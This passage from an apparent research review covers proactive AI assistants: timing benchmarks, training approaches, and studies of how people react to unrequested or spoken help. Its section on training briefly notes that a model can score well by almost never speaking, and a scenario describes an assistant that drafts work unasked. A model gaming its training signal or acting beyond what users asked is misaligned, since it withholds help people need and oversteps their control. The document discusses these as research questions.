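Andrist and colleagues also tried a timer without a camera or language model. For each step, it waited ten seconds longer than an expert had needed. It was wrong on 18.7 per cent of steps and saved 23.6 per cent of the time that could be saved. Few combinations of model and prompt clearly beat timers of this kind. The researchers left out slower reasoning models because a live assistant has to answer quickly, so these results don't show how well models could do with more time.

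ESTP-Bench, another test with first-person video, checks whether a model gives the right answer within the right interval. According to Tang and colleagues, it has 890 videos and 2,264 questions with timed answers that people verified.

In conversation, the assistant must also guess where the discussion is heading. For *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 89 people held 35 typed group chats, such as planning a trip or discussing research. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped them. For each message, they then either marked the best turn and the range of acceptable turns, or rejected the message. These labels are unusually good evidence because they come from the people the messages would have interrupted.

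The researchers gave each message to a model and replayed the chat one turn at a time. Once the model chose a turn to send the message, the choice was final. Across 15 models in 28 configurations, the chosen turn matched at least one participant's ideal turn 19.0 per cent of the time. The best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, reached 32.8 per cent. A random choice would have matched 3.7 per cent of the time.

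Most of the errors came from stepping in too early. The model sent the message before any participant would have accepted it in 46.4 per cent of cases, and after every participant had stopped welcoming it in only 1.0 per cent. On average, models sent the message about a quarter of the way through a chat, while participants placed it about halfway.

When the models could read the whole chat first, 92.7 per cent of their choices fell within at least one person's acceptable range, so they could recognise a good moment in hindsight. But an assistant has to choose during the chat, and a test that shows it the full transcript will make it look much better than it is. Even seeing the next five turns raised the share of ideal choices only from 19.0 to 22.4 per cent.

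Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reasoning that 13 of the models wrote before deciding. In 92.8 per cent of cases, the stated reason for speaking was that the message was relevant to the current turn. The reasoning considered waiting for a better moment in only 0.14 per cent of cases. A fact about hotel prices is relevant as soon as someone mentions a trip, but it is more useful once the group starts discussing where to stay.

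People who hadn't taken part in the chats found the task hard too. They matched an ideal turn in 23.7 per cent of cases and were too early in 39.7 per cent. They did better than the average model but worse than the best one. These results suggest that people's timing isn't reliable either, at least when they join a conversation between strangers.

This test is less informative about whether a model can tell when to stay silent altogether, because nearly every message belonged somewhere in the chat. Participants rejected a message outright in only 44 of 1,091 judgements.

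All these scores are for particular models at particular dates, and later models may well produce fewer false alarms. GPT-5.2, which did badly on PIRA-Bench in March, is older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wang and colleagues tested in October. But the October results show that speaking too soon was still common among newer models.

### How developers train models for timing

The easiest way to tell a model when to step in is to write instructions into the prompt. *LLAMAPIE* (2025), which describes an assistant that whispers through earbuds, includes such rules in a prompt for generating example dialogues. The assistant should whisper one to three words, and only when this "truly enhances the conversation". If the wearer ignores a hint, the assistant may repeat it once, or at most twice if the hint is still relevant.

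A limit on repetition is easy to follow, but "truly enhances" leaves the model to decide when to step in. If a model treats anything relevant as an enhancement, it will speak too early and too often, as the models in the group chats did. A developer can write a stricter rule, but then the assistant will miss more opportunities to help. Tang and colleagues add that fixed thresholds transfer poorly from one user to another.

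Developers can also train a model on labelled examples, but its errors then depend on the mix of examples. If nearly all of them call for silence, the model can do well in training by almost never speaking, whereas if half of them call for help, it may speak far too often in real use. Suppose 2 out of 100 moments need help, and a model chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time both when help is needed and when it isn't. It will step in about twelve times, and fewer than two of those interventions will be useful.

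A label that marks one exact moment causes a different problem, because a reminder one minute later counts as a mistake even if the user would have been just as happy with it. *ProActor*, a method for agents that schedule tasks from conversations, instead marks the full period in which an action would be appropriate and trains the agent on that. Fu and colleagues account for some errors being worse than others by using the same error weights in training as in testing. A developer who considers a false alarm twice as bad as a missed opportunity can then train the model with that weighting.

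With reinforcement learning, the model tries different choices and learns from the rewards. If it gets one point when a user accepts help, loses one when the user rejects it and gets nothing for silence, it will learn to speak only when acceptance is more likely than not. It would stop giving a warning that people accept 30 per cent of the time, even if the warning prevents a serious loss for those who accept it. Training with a simulated user can also give the model habits that real people dislike. Tang and colleagues point out that if the training never offers silence as a choice, the model learns only what to say, not whether to say it.

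### Is there anything to score against?

Tao An's survey *When Should the Agent Speak?* argues that evaluation is the field's bottleneck. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers rigorously worked out how much interruptions harm people, but no assistant they had could do much once it got someone's attention. Since 2024, researchers have had capable assistants but have rarely drawn on the older work. Some account for false alarms, while others consider mental load, breaches of social norms or computing costs, but nobody combines them.

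According to An, general assistants lack an agreed outcome to measure, such as the step count for an exercise app. Without one, developers can train a model to score well on a particular test but can't be sure that a higher score means better help.

An proposes a benchmark that includes an explicit penalty for interrupting. The cautious and eager assistants in the table above show why this matters. Suppose each useful intervention earns 10 points. If a needless interruption subtracts 1 point, the eager assistant scores 16 and the cautious one 10. If it subtracts 4, the eager assistant scores only 4. The two tie at a penalty of 2.5, so ranking them requires deciding how bad an interruption is. F1 always ranks the cautious assistant first without making that judgement explicit.

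So far the proposal is a design. An applied its measures automatically to 131.5 hours of artificially seeded labels and found that they could distinguish between several reference policies. This check is necessary, but it can't show that the measures match what people want. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give an interruption, and that will differ between a surgeon at work and a retired person reading the news.

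Participants in the group chats chose when they would have wanted each message, and their judgements are probably the best labels available for that setting. But the participants made these judgements after reading the whole conversation, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish whether a message would have improved the discussion.

### What a replay can't show

In a recording, the person behaves the same way whatever the model does. A real user who gets three useless suggestions may ignore a good one later, or switch the assistant off. An early message in a group chat could also change the rest of the discussion. The group-chat test covers only one message at a time, so it can't measure how users lose patience over repeated messages.

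Tang and colleagues compared 13 tests and studies of proactive help. Eleven measured no outcomes for people, and the other two measured only short sessions. One involved 12 people for about an hour. The other, SCALA, followed 1,508 students' use of a classroom assistant for a semester, but by design it didn't link queries to students' identities, so it couldn't show whether any individual student benefited over time.

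Andrist and colleagues still defend testing on recordings first. With so many false starts, a live study would mostly measure how annoyed people get when an assistant is wrong, and researchers would learn little about good timing. They suggest stepping in only when several signals agree, for instance when the step looks finished, the person isn't speaking and a plausible amount of time has passed. This is sensible for a first live trial, although the assistant would step in later and less often.

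Researchers who run live trials will also need better questionnaires. Zargham and colleagues note that widely used ones, such as the System Usability Scale, have been validated only for systems that wait for instructions, and often don't measure whether the system acted at an appropriate time. An assistant could get a good usability rating from people who found it easy to operate but wished it had spoken at other times.

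## How do people react to help they did not request?

The parent may be grateful when her assistant points out the clash, or she may feel caught out for having missed it. Researchers have mostly studied the second reaction by asking people to imagine an offer of help at work. On average, people like such help slightly less when they haven't asked for it. Trials with working assistants have had more encouraging results, but they were small and short.

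### When help feels like criticism

Offering unrequested help is usually kind, but it can also suggest that the recipient looks unable to cope. Psychologists call the resulting worry about one's competence or standing "self-threat". People who ask for help have already decided to admit that they need it, but when help arrives unasked, someone else has made that judgement about them. They may defend themselves by refusing the help or thinking less of the helper.

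Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether people react to software this way. In their first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a client presentation as part of a consulting team. Harari and Amir chose this task because other people judge presentations, so competence and authorship matter. Each participant read one of four versions. In one, a message from ChatGPT pops up while they are working, offering help and telling them to upload the data. In another, they open ChatGPT and ask for the same help, and it agrees. The other two versions replace ChatGPT with Taylor, a colleague who writes to them on Microsoft Teams.

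Harari and Amir preregistered their second experiment, which had 571 participants. This time the helper was PPointAI, an invented PowerPoint add-on. One group imagined asking it for help. Another read an unrequested offer of help that ended with "Would you like me to proceed?" In the third group's scenario, PPointAI had taken "the liberty" of making a draft presentation from their data.

Participants then rated five statements about self-threat, such as whether the helper made them question their competence or challenged their status. They also rated how willing they were to accept the help, how useful they expected it to be, and how likely they were to use the technology in future. The table gives average ratings for three of these measures on a scale of 1 to 7.

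| Helper and type of help | Self-threat | Willingness to accept | Expected usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 | 5.79 |
| Colleague, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 | 5.44 |
| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 | 5.31 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 | 5.08 |
| PPointAI, requested | 2.47 | 5.38 | 5.52 |
| PPointAI, offered help | 2.93 | 4.88 | 5.27 |
| PPointAI, provided a draft | 2.84 | 5.08 | 5.38 |

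Participants rated unrequested help as more threatening than requested help in every comparison, but even unrequested help scored below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the average participant disagreed that the helper was a threat. The average participant was also more willing than unwilling to accept unrequested help. For ChatGPT, the difference between requested and unrequested help was a third of a point and accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variation in ratings. For the colleague, it was a full point and accounted for 6.9 per cent. In the second experiment, the type of help accounted for 2.2 per cent.

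Participants also found unrequested help no more threatening from ChatGPT than from a colleague, Taylor. Only when they had asked for help did they find it less threatening from Taylor. Harari and Amir suggest this is because people can return a colleague's favour, so accepting it feels like part of a fair exchange. Some participants may also have expected others to think less of them for using ChatGPT, since one of the five statements was about losing status by using the helper's ideas.

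The parent's clash has nothing to do with her job, but being organised about her child's school may matter to her just as much. "The school has just moved your meeting" seems less likely to sting than "You have missed a clash", because it describes what has changed rather than a mistake she made. However, Harari and Amir didn't compare different wordings of the same news.

### Is it worse to go ahead than to offer?

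People felt about as threatened when PPointAI made a draft without asking (mean self-threat 2.84) as when it asked first (2.93), and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.52). Harari and Amir had expected that an offer might be less threatening because it leaves people a choice. They conclude that asking for confirmation may do little to reduce the threat once someone has taken the unrequested help as a comment on their ability.

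The result doesn't prove that offers and automatic help are equally threatening. Based on calculations from the published figures, an offer could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 points less threatening than automatic help to almost 0.4 points more. The offer also asked the person to upload data and wait, while the automatic help came with a finished draft, which may have made up for the lack of choice.

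The person can also ignore a draft, so the experiment can't show how people would react to an assistant that sends the presentation to the client, or moves a dental appointment, without asking.

Trials with working software suggest that people want a choice before an assistant takes over part of their screen, but may not want to answer a question before they can read one useful line. In *ProAgent* (2025), 20 people tried a proactive assistant in daily life and compared it with simpler systems. Some found the simpler systems less useful because these often asked whether they needed help instead of just giving the information. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), seven programmers saw an early version of a coding assistant and found it intrusive that a chat panel opened by itself. They preferred a small notice that let them decide whether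 to open the panel.

### Help from someone better at the job

*The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) reports an experiment with 199 software developers. The developers found help more threatening when the system started it than when they started it themselves, but only if the system was more competent than they were.

People's reactions also depend on how much they identify with the task. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) used written scenarios with 135 people. Unrequested help threatened their self-image more when the task was important to their identity. A novelist may therefore resent an assistant that rewrites her opening paragraph unasked, even if she welcomes one that files her receipts.

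Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024) report a similar result in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, another experiment in which people imagined being helped. Unrequested help lowered people's sense of their own competence more than requested help did, and this also made them less satisfied with the system. These three studies agree with Harari and Amir, but they share several authors and much of their method, so they support the finding less strongly than three studies by unconnected teams would.

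### What colleagues think

Unrequested help can also change how others see a person. In *The New Social Image* (2026), Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian showed 50 people four videos of a team meeting. A speaker in a clay pot, on the table in front of the team lead, played the part of his AI assistant, TAI. TAI gave either good or poor advice, and it spoke either when asked or unprompted. The half of the participants who were supervisors in their own jobs answered as if they were the team lead. The other half, who reported to a supervisor, answered as if they were members of his team.

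The table shows how the two groups rated the lead's confidence in his own abilities and how much TAI seemed to be his superior, both on scales from 1 to 7.

| TAI in the video | Confidence: lead's view | Confidence: team's view | TAI as superior: lead's view | TAI as superior: team's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor advice, when asked | 4.55 | 5.05 | 1.56 | 1.76 |
| Poor advice, unasked | 3.87 | 4.73 | 2.12 | 1.52 |
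| Good advice, when asked | 5.79 | 5.61 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Good advice, unasked | 4.21 | 4.59 | 5.20 | 4.48 |

Participants saw the lead as most confident when TAI was competent but waited to be consulted. When it gave equally good advice unasked, he seemed less confident and TAI began to look like his boss. Participants also found his job less meaningful and less satisfying in that version, and one described him as "TAI's assistant". Poor advice threatened his position less because he could correct it.

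Participants who answered as the lead felt more positive about the situation when TAI was competent, while those who answered as his team felt less positive. Some of those answering as the team thought he consulted TAI because he had few ideas himself. When TAI was incompetent, they admired how he handled it, while those answering as the lead found it frustrating. So an assistant can make someone's work easier and still lower her colleagues' opinion of her, even if she asked for its help.

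The videos don't isolate the effect of initiative, however. In the version with good unasked advice, the lead begins "For the next quarter…" and TAI finishes the sentence. It does the same when he says "we can start by…", and later cuts off another team member. Most people would be annoyed by a colleague who did this, however good the ideas were. TAI also spoke aloud, and part of the reaction may have been to the voice. A competent assistant that waited for a pause, or sent the lead a private note, might not have hurt his standing. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test either approach.

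### People who used a working assistant

Kuo and colleagues built their coding assistant, ProAIDE, into a professional code editor, and 15 developers used it in their normal work for five days. It could offer suggestions about code quality at three points: when a developer's request to the AI was ambiguous, just after she declined an AI edit, and after she committed her changes (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). She could open, dismiss or ignore each suggestion.

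| When ProAIDE stepped in | Times | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% | not given |
| After an ambiguous request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After a declined edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

One developer said the offers after a declined edit felt "like advertisement". After a commit, developers had finished writing and were ready to review their work. This fits the earlier research on breakpoints. However, ProAIDE offered different kinds of help at the three points, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

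In the survey at the end of the trial, two-thirds of the developers felt that the suggestions helped them finish tasks more quickly, and their mean usability rating was 72.8 out of 100, which is above average. However, only 27 per cent considered the suggestions reliable, and 47 per cent felt comfortable accepting them. People can evidently find an assistant useful without trusting it much, as long as they can check its suggestions.

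ProAIDE also pointed out things that developers hadn't thought to ask about. One developer, who was following a guide, didn't realise that loading a file might cause an error until the assistant mentioned it. This is the best argument for offering unrequested help, since people can't ask for help with a problem they don't know they have.

Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to a suggestion when ProAIDE started the chat, compared with 101 seconds when they started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. But developers may have asked about harder problems than the ones ProAIDE raised, so the difference doesn't show that each unrequested suggestion saved them almost a minute.

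Two trials with writers offer evidence on whether unrequested help takes control away from people. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) reports that unrequested suggestions didn't reduce writers' sense that the text was theirs, although the researchers had expected them to. One possible reason is that requested and unrequested suggestions appeared in the same place, so writers often couldn't tell them apart. Another possible reason is that writers found unrequested suggestions easy to reject because they had put no effort into getting them. However, one participant who liked help with phrasing said that unsolicited ideas about the theme felt as if "my territory was invaded".

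In *MindCopilot* (2026), writers rated how much control they felt they had over when and how an assistant stepped in. Twelve of 30 rated their control "bad" with a version that waited for them to start, but only one did with the most advanced proactive version, which adapted its behaviour. The waiting version should in theory have given writers complete control over timing, so their ratings probably also reflected how it helped. Someone who has to explain every request and still gets the wrong kind of help may not feel in control, even if they chose when to ask.

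### What these studies can and can't measure

An imagined scenario lets researchers give everyone the same message and change one part at a time. It also makes large samples affordable, which allowed Harari and Amir to detect a difference of a third of a point. But participants judged a helper with no track record and never saw whether its work was any good. Their answers are first reactions, and people who say they would refuse help may still accept it when a deadline is an hour away.

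Studying real use adds those missing details but creates other problems. Kuo and colleagues recruited from the research panel of JetBrains, the company that makes the program. Participants had to use AI regularly, and 80 per cent used it several times a day. Twenty-nine people qualified, but only 15 took an active part. The number of computers on which developers used ProAIDE fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth. The share of suggestions that people opened stayed stable over those days, but some people may still have grown tired of the suggestions, since those who did may have stopped using the tool.

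The same problem affects opinions of consumer assistants. People who try Muse or a dot in its first months have chosen to, and those who dislike the idea of an assistant contacting them never appear in the reviews. A company that later turns the feature on by default, as OpenAI did for Enterprise workspaces, will reach many people who would not have chosen it.

Five days is also too short to show how reactions settle. Even the longer trials are short. *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2025) followed 12 people for two weeks as they used a proactive agent to plan their day. Interest in an assistant's messages could fade over time, as the effect of suggestions did in the HeartSteps trial, but so could self-threat. Once the parent has seen her assistant flag forty clashes, most of them other people's fault, she is less likely to take the next one as a comment on her. No one has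 followed users of a general assistant long enough to show which change is larger.

### Do people dislike initiative itself?

The evidence is consistent with two explanations. People may dislike it when a system takes the initiative at all, or they may dislike only initiative that is wrong, badly timed or beyond their control. Developers could solve the problem with better models and better timing only if the second explanation is right.

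Harari and Amir's experiments are the best support for the first reading. Nothing in their scenarios suggests that the help was bad, yet people preferred help they had asked for, and the chance to decline made no measurable difference. But the unrequested messages arrived while the person in the scenario was working, with no sign that she was stuck, whereas she chose the moment when she requested help. Some participants may have objected to the interruption more than to the help being unrequested.

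Self-threat also seems to explain only part of the reaction. In the first experiment, each extra point of threat was associated with a 0.42-point drop in willingness to accept help. ChatGPT's unrequested message raised threat by 0.33 points, which would account for about 0.14 of the 0.52-point fall in willingness. The same rough calculation for PPointAI's offer gives 0.22 of 0.50 points. The rest could come from annoyance, doubts about uploading data to a program that had just appeared, or anything else the researchers didn't measure. They also didn't vary self-threat separately, so even the part it appears to explain is uncertain.

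ProAIDE is evidence against the strong form of the first reading. If developers disliked all initiative, they should have been about equally unreceptive at all three points, but they opened suggestions much more often after a commit than after a declined edit. *Is That Clear?* (2026) is further evidence against it, since people whose assistant asked clarifying questions felt better understood and more satisfied with the assistant. The assistant took some initiative, but within a task the user had started, so its questions could hardly imply that the user had failed to notice a need for help. The researchers warn that such questions may also change how much people check the answer.

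Control also matters, and a yes-or-no question may not give people enough of it. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), people rated an assistant's behaviour in a series of illustrated situations, and the researchers concluded that users value an assistant that learns steadily and that they can correct. Harari and Amir propose letting people set the general level of initiative, with different levels for different tasks, so that someone could allow unrequested help with her calendar but not with her presentations. There is also some evidence that people prefer a moderate level of initiative. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Peng and colleagues in which service robots helped people make a decision. People preferred a robot that guessed what they needed and checked with them to one that made strong assumptions and went ahead.

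The second reading can't explain everything either, because Adam and colleagues found that only the more competent system was threatening. If people objected only to mistakes, a more competent assistant should always be more welcome. The result suggests that some people object to what good help seems to imply about them, and greater accuracy won't remove that objection.

People seem to react slightly worse on average to help they did not request, mainly in work they take pride in, but timing and control seem to affect acceptance more. This comparison is tentative because the evidence on unrequested help comes from people imagining it, and the evidence on timing and control comes from small trials. A better test would show people the same suggestion either unasked or after they press a help button, and either at a breakpoint or in the middle of a task. Researchers would need to run it for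 several months with people who hadn't volunteered for a proactive assistant, and count how many switch the assistant off.

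## Why does an assistant that speaks first feel more assertive than a notification?

Designers of voice assistants often assume that an unexpected spoken remark bothers people more than an unexpected message on a screen. In *Building Proactive Voice Assistants*, Miksik, Munasinghe and colleagues (2020) write that unwanted speech is much more irritating than a phone notification, and that one badly timed remark can make someone angry. There are good reasons to expect this, but they treated it as a starting point for their design and didn't measure it.

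Suppose the parent is cooking on Tuesday evening, with a neighbour at the kitchen table, when her assistant detects the clash between the school and the dentist. It could deliver the reminder in four ways.

| Form | What reaches her | Time it takes | What the neighbour learns | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge (a number on an app's icon) | Something is waiting | None until she looks | Nothing | The badge stays |
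| Banner (a line of text on her phone) | The clash, if she glances at the screen | A second or two | Nothing, unless he sees the screen | She can usually find it later in a list |
| Chime | Something has happened | About a second | She may have a message | She has to look at her phone to find out more |
| Spoken sentence | The clash | About eight seconds | The clash | She has to remember it or ask to hear it again |

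Speaking at about 150 words a minute, an assistant takes about eight seconds to say, "Your meeting at the school has moved to Thursday at four, which clashes with your dental appointment at half past three."

Only the banner and the spoken sentence mention the clash, so they make the fairest comparison. The chime helps separate the effect of sound from that of words because, like the sentence, she can't avoid hearing it, but it contains no words. If she dislikes the spoken reminder, she may be objecting to the noise, the words, the timing or her lack of control. An experiment could separate these by delivering the same words at the same moment, randomly as a silent banner, a banner with a chime, or speech.

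*Proactive behavior in voice assistants* (Bérubé, Nißen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 user studies published up to December 2023. None compares a spoken everyday reminder with a notification, and neither do the other studies discussed below. The closest is a 2022 experiment by Pakdamanian and colleagues, in which 20 people sat in a mock-up of a self-driving car. In one version, the car always spoke its warnings. In the other, it switched between speech, text, vibration and visual signals, depending on whether the driver was playing a game, talking or reading. Drivers reacted faster with the second version and found it less mentally demanding, but if anything they rated it more disruptive. Because that version also included some speech, the experiment can't show whether a voice is more intrusive than a notification.

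Researchers have measured how people react to assistants that speak, but not how much of the reaction is due to the voice, so explanations for why speech feels assertive are mostly inferences.

### Speech takes time and seems to want an answer

A reader can skim a message or leave it for later, but a listener has to follow at the speaker's pace. Bérubé and colleagues note that this makes long answers or several options hard to present by voice, and that going back or browsing is harder than on a screen. If the parent is counting spoonfuls of flour when the assistant starts speaking, she either loses count or misses the message.

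Miksik and colleagues saw this problem when they tested a talking robot in a London laboratory furnished like a living room. Twenty people came for three visits each and sat in pairs on a sofa, watching short films, reading or chatting while the robot read out emails, appointments, news and traffic reports. It had 12 updates to deliver in a 20-minute session and 26 in a 40-minute one, about one every minute and a half. Participants struggled to follow long emails and news items. They asked for shorter summaries and for ways to pause, skip or repeat an update, all of which are easy with text on a phone.

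In some sessions, the robot announced each update as it arrived. In others, it put important updates first, grouped minor ones together and held private ones until the person was alone. People strongly preferred the second approach when there were many updates, and several complained that they couldn't concentrate with the first. The robot spoke in both cases, so speech alone can't explain the complaints. One participant liked the spoken updates because they removed the need to check a phone.

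Speech may also feel assertive because it seems to require a reply. In a 1968 study of how telephone calls begin, the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff described a ringing phone, or someone calling out a name, as a "summons". People who summon someone expect an answer, notice if none comes, and often try again. Once someone answers, the caller has to explain what they want. By this reasoning, a badge requires very little of the parent, and a chime prompts her to look at her phone. When the assistant says "Did you see that the school has moved your meeting?", she is expected to reply within a second or two, and silence might feel rude.

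One of the studies in the review, by Jarusriboonchai and colleagues (2014), fits this account. Eighteen pairs of strangers sat in a coffee room with smartphones that asked them questions aloud. People mostly reacted to what the phones said in 15 of the sessions, and let the phones lead the conversation in 12. They developed the conversation beyond answering the questions in only seven. But strangers in an experiment may be glad of something to talk about and may feel that they ought to cooperate, which could also explain why they followed the phones' lead.

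At home, the pressure to reply seems much weaker. Wei and colleagues (2021) placed smart speakers in the homes of seven people and had them ask about mood and current activity. When a speaker went straight into its questions, people responded only 38 per cent of the time. Some may not have heard it, but the low response rate still suggests that people find it easier to ignore a machine than a guest.

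### A voice that gives advice

In *Wired for Speech* (2005), Clifford Nass and Scott Brave argue that people apply the habits of human conversation to artificial voices, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. If so, a spoken reminder could seem more forward than a banner with the same message, because it is like someone walking into the room to speak to you rather than leaving a note.

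However, how forward a voice seems depends on its manner. Mennicken and colleagues (2016) had 41 people act out daily routines with two versions of a talking smart home, one cheerful and outgoing, the other calm and conscientious. Sixty-one per cent preferred the calm version, and people described the outgoing one as patronising and as a stranger in their home. Text can also seem pushy. In early experiments by Nass and others, people judged a computer to be dominant or submissive from the wording on its screen. So a bluntly worded notification might feel more assertive than a gentle voice.

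Linguists have another explanation, which concerns the message more than the voice. In their theory of politeness, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson call a person's public self-image "face". It includes the wish for other people's approval and the wish to act without interference. Advice and reminders threaten the second of these, because they put some pressure on the listener to do something, and they can threaten the first if they imply criticism. Brown and Levinson express the seriousness of such a threat as a rough sum:

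W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition their culture considers the act to be. As W rises, speakers tend to be more polite. A friend can say "You'll miss the dentist" without preamble, whereas a new employee would probably put it more gently to a manager.

If people treat a voice as a social actor, they may expect the same tact from it as from a person. But politeness theory also applies to written messages, and earlier experiments found self-threat when people only read about an unrequested offer of help. The theory is therefore better at explaining why a reminder might annoy the parent than why a spoken reminder would be worse than a banner.

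The most detailed experiment on spoken advice is by Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues (2024), in *Hey Genie, You Got Me Thinking about My Menu Choices!*. Thirty students and staff at the University of Luxembourg ordered three meals from "Food Genie", a voice that they believed was an automatic assistant. It was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the system, and a researcher chose which recorded lines to play. With the first meal, Food Genie only took the order. The other two versions followed in random order:

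- **Unrequested feedback:** after the person had chosen a dish, the voice mentioned that it was high in cholesterol and asked whether they would like to reconsider.
- **Feedback with permission:** after the person had chosen all three courses, the voice said that it had feedback on one of them and asked whether they would like to hear it. If they agreed, it told them that the dish was high in salt.

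The table shows how people's average ratings differed from those for the version without feedback.

| Version | Appropriate (1–11) | Persuasive (1–7) | Confident (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested feedback | −1.00 | +0.93 | −0.53 |
| Feedback with permission | −0.73 | +0.67 | −0.57 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the 0.73-point fall in appropriateness. People also listened to the menu again more often with either kind of feedback. Higher persuasiveness with lower confidence is surprising, because an assertive speaker would normally be both persuasive and confident. It seems a voice can pressure people without sounding confident, perhaps because both versions ended by asking people whether they wanted to reconsider.

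Participants rated unrequested feedback only 0.27 points less appropriate than feedback given with permission, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In interviews, however, 11 people preferred the voice to ask first, nine noticed no difference, and nobody preferred unrequested feedback. The two versions also spoke at different moments and about different nutrients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking permission. Everyone used the version without feedback first, so some of the fall in ratings may have come from the order.

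The interviews only partly support the idea that people treat a voice as a person. One participant felt guilty about ignoring the advice because the voice sounded real. Another reacted to a robot's advice with "Who are you to be telling me that?" But 12 people preferred to get such feedback from a machine, compared with four who preferred a human, and one thought the same remark from a waiter would be more offensive. So a human-sounding voice may create some social pressure, while knowing that it is a machine makes its advice somewhat less offensive.

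### Who else can hear it?

If the assistant speaks in the kitchen, the neighbour learns where the parent will be on Thursday and that she has double-booked herself. A banner notification would keep this private. Speech may therefore be more embarrassing than text, even when the wording is the same.

Privacy was the most widely discussed topic in the London experiment. Almost all the participants were annoyed when the robot read out personal messages in front of someone else. They liked it much better when the robot waited, then announced that they were "finally alone" and that it could update them about personal matters, though one participant pointed out that the door was still open.

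The problem is more serious at work, as Ahire and Rohs found in *Designing Proactive Voice Interfaces*. They built WorkFit, an assistant to look after office workers' health. It would say, for example, that someone's heartbeat was too high and offer a breathing exercise. Users pointed out that colleagues could easily understand such messages. Ahire and Rohs recommend saving speech for urgent matters, including stress. But stress is also among the things many people would least like their colleagues to hear about, so urgency and privacy can conflict.

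Other people's presence makes less difference when the assistant reveals nothing. Cha and colleagues (2020) put smart speakers in 20 dormitory rooms, each shared by two students, and had them ask "Is now a good time to talk?" According to the review, students were available 55 per cent of the time when alone and 50 per cent when their roommate was there. The small gap suggests the main problem with speaking in front of others may be what the assistant reveals, although roommates are also more used to each other than colleagues or strangers are.

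A voice can also be unwelcome when nobody else can hear it. In *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI*, Selland (2026) describes how Apple's Workout Buddy began praising him through his earphones at the gym, a feature he had apparently agreed to while clicking through a set-up screen. The message was private and flattering, so neither embarrassment nor criticism explains why he found it intrusive. This is only one man's experience, but it illustrates that a spoken message can still interrupt someone when earphones keep it private.

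### When do people accept a spoken opening?

In the dormitory study, students' answers about whether they were available varied widely with what they were doing. They were available 96 per cent of the time when they had just come in, 92 per cent when using the internet or their phones, and 85 per cent when doing chores. They were unavailable 89 per cent of the time when getting ready for bed, 82 per cent when working or studying, and 74 per cent when talking to someone face to face.

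Coming in and leaving are both natural breakpoints, but students were unavailable 65 per cent of the time when on their way out. Someone leaving may be late and have less time to listen than someone who has just come home. A speaker that detects only movement near the door could therefore speak at one of the worst moments instead of one of the best. The figures also measure willingness to talk in general, so a student who turned down a conversation about nothing in particular might still have wanted to hear about a cancelled exam.

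People don't usually imagine an assistant speaking first. Völkel and colleagues (2021) asked 205 people to write conversations with a perfect voice assistant for a range of everyday situations, and the assistant began only 8.1 per cent of them. The share rose to 27.3 per cent when the user was playing loud music and had neighbours who were sensitive to noise. The participants may have been thinking of the assistants they knew, which mostly waited for a command, so the low overall figure is weak evidence that they would dislike being spoken to.

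In a small experiment, six people each spent three hours in a furnished flat doing ordinary things such as cooking, reading and watching television. Six others watched them by camera from a control room, operated the lights and other devices, and typed what the assistant would say. The residents readily refused or ignored the assistant's suggestions, sometimes even when they liked them. If the parent says "not now" about the dentist, she may be glad to know about the clash but not want to deal with it while cooking. An assistant that took this as dislike might wrongly stop telling her about clashes.

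Unrequested speech can also divide opinion. Szpektor and colleagues (2020) tested an assistant that volunteered extra information when people asked about American basketball. In a laboratory comparison, people rated its conversations 4.45 out of 5, compared with 3.89 for the ordinary Google Assistant. In a trial with real users, both praise and complaints increased. The users had already started the conversation, so the assistant was adding to an answer rather than speaking first.

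### How to soften a spoken opening

A sound or movement before the first word gives people time to start listening. In one of its two modes, the London robot spent about two seconds turning towards the person and lighting up before it spoke. Most participants liked this. Without it, some weren't ready for the update, and one missed the beginning. The warning adds two seconds to the interruption, which is less than it would take to repeat a missed sentence.

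In a test by Wei and colleagues, people responded 43 per cent of the time when the speaker first played a tone, 38 per cent when it started directly, and 36 per cent when it first asked, "Hey, are you available?" The test had only seven participants, so these differences are too small to establish which opening works best. Bérubé and colleagues report that people liked being asked first, while Dubiel and colleagues report that people preferred the tone.

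Asking permission protects private information and lets the listener refuse before hearing the message. But the question is itself an unrequested spoken remark. If the parent's assistant asks whether she has a moment and waits for her reply before giving a three-second message, the request may take more of her time than the message. Asking is more useful when the message is long, sensitive or likely to start a conversation. "I have something about Thursday. Shall I tell you now?" would reveal very little to the neighbour and let the parent easily postpone the message.

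Ahire and Rohs prefer that an assistant begin with something quieter, such as a vibration, a sound or a message on a screen, and speak only if the person doesn't respond. They report that people strongly favoured this approach over immediate speech in a test of an earlier system. But someone may not respond because she didn't notice the vibration or because she chose to ignore it. In the second case, speaking overrides her choice. A developer could avoid this by letting her dismiss the message with one tap, and by allowing the assistant to speak only if she hasn't dismissed it and the matter can't wait.

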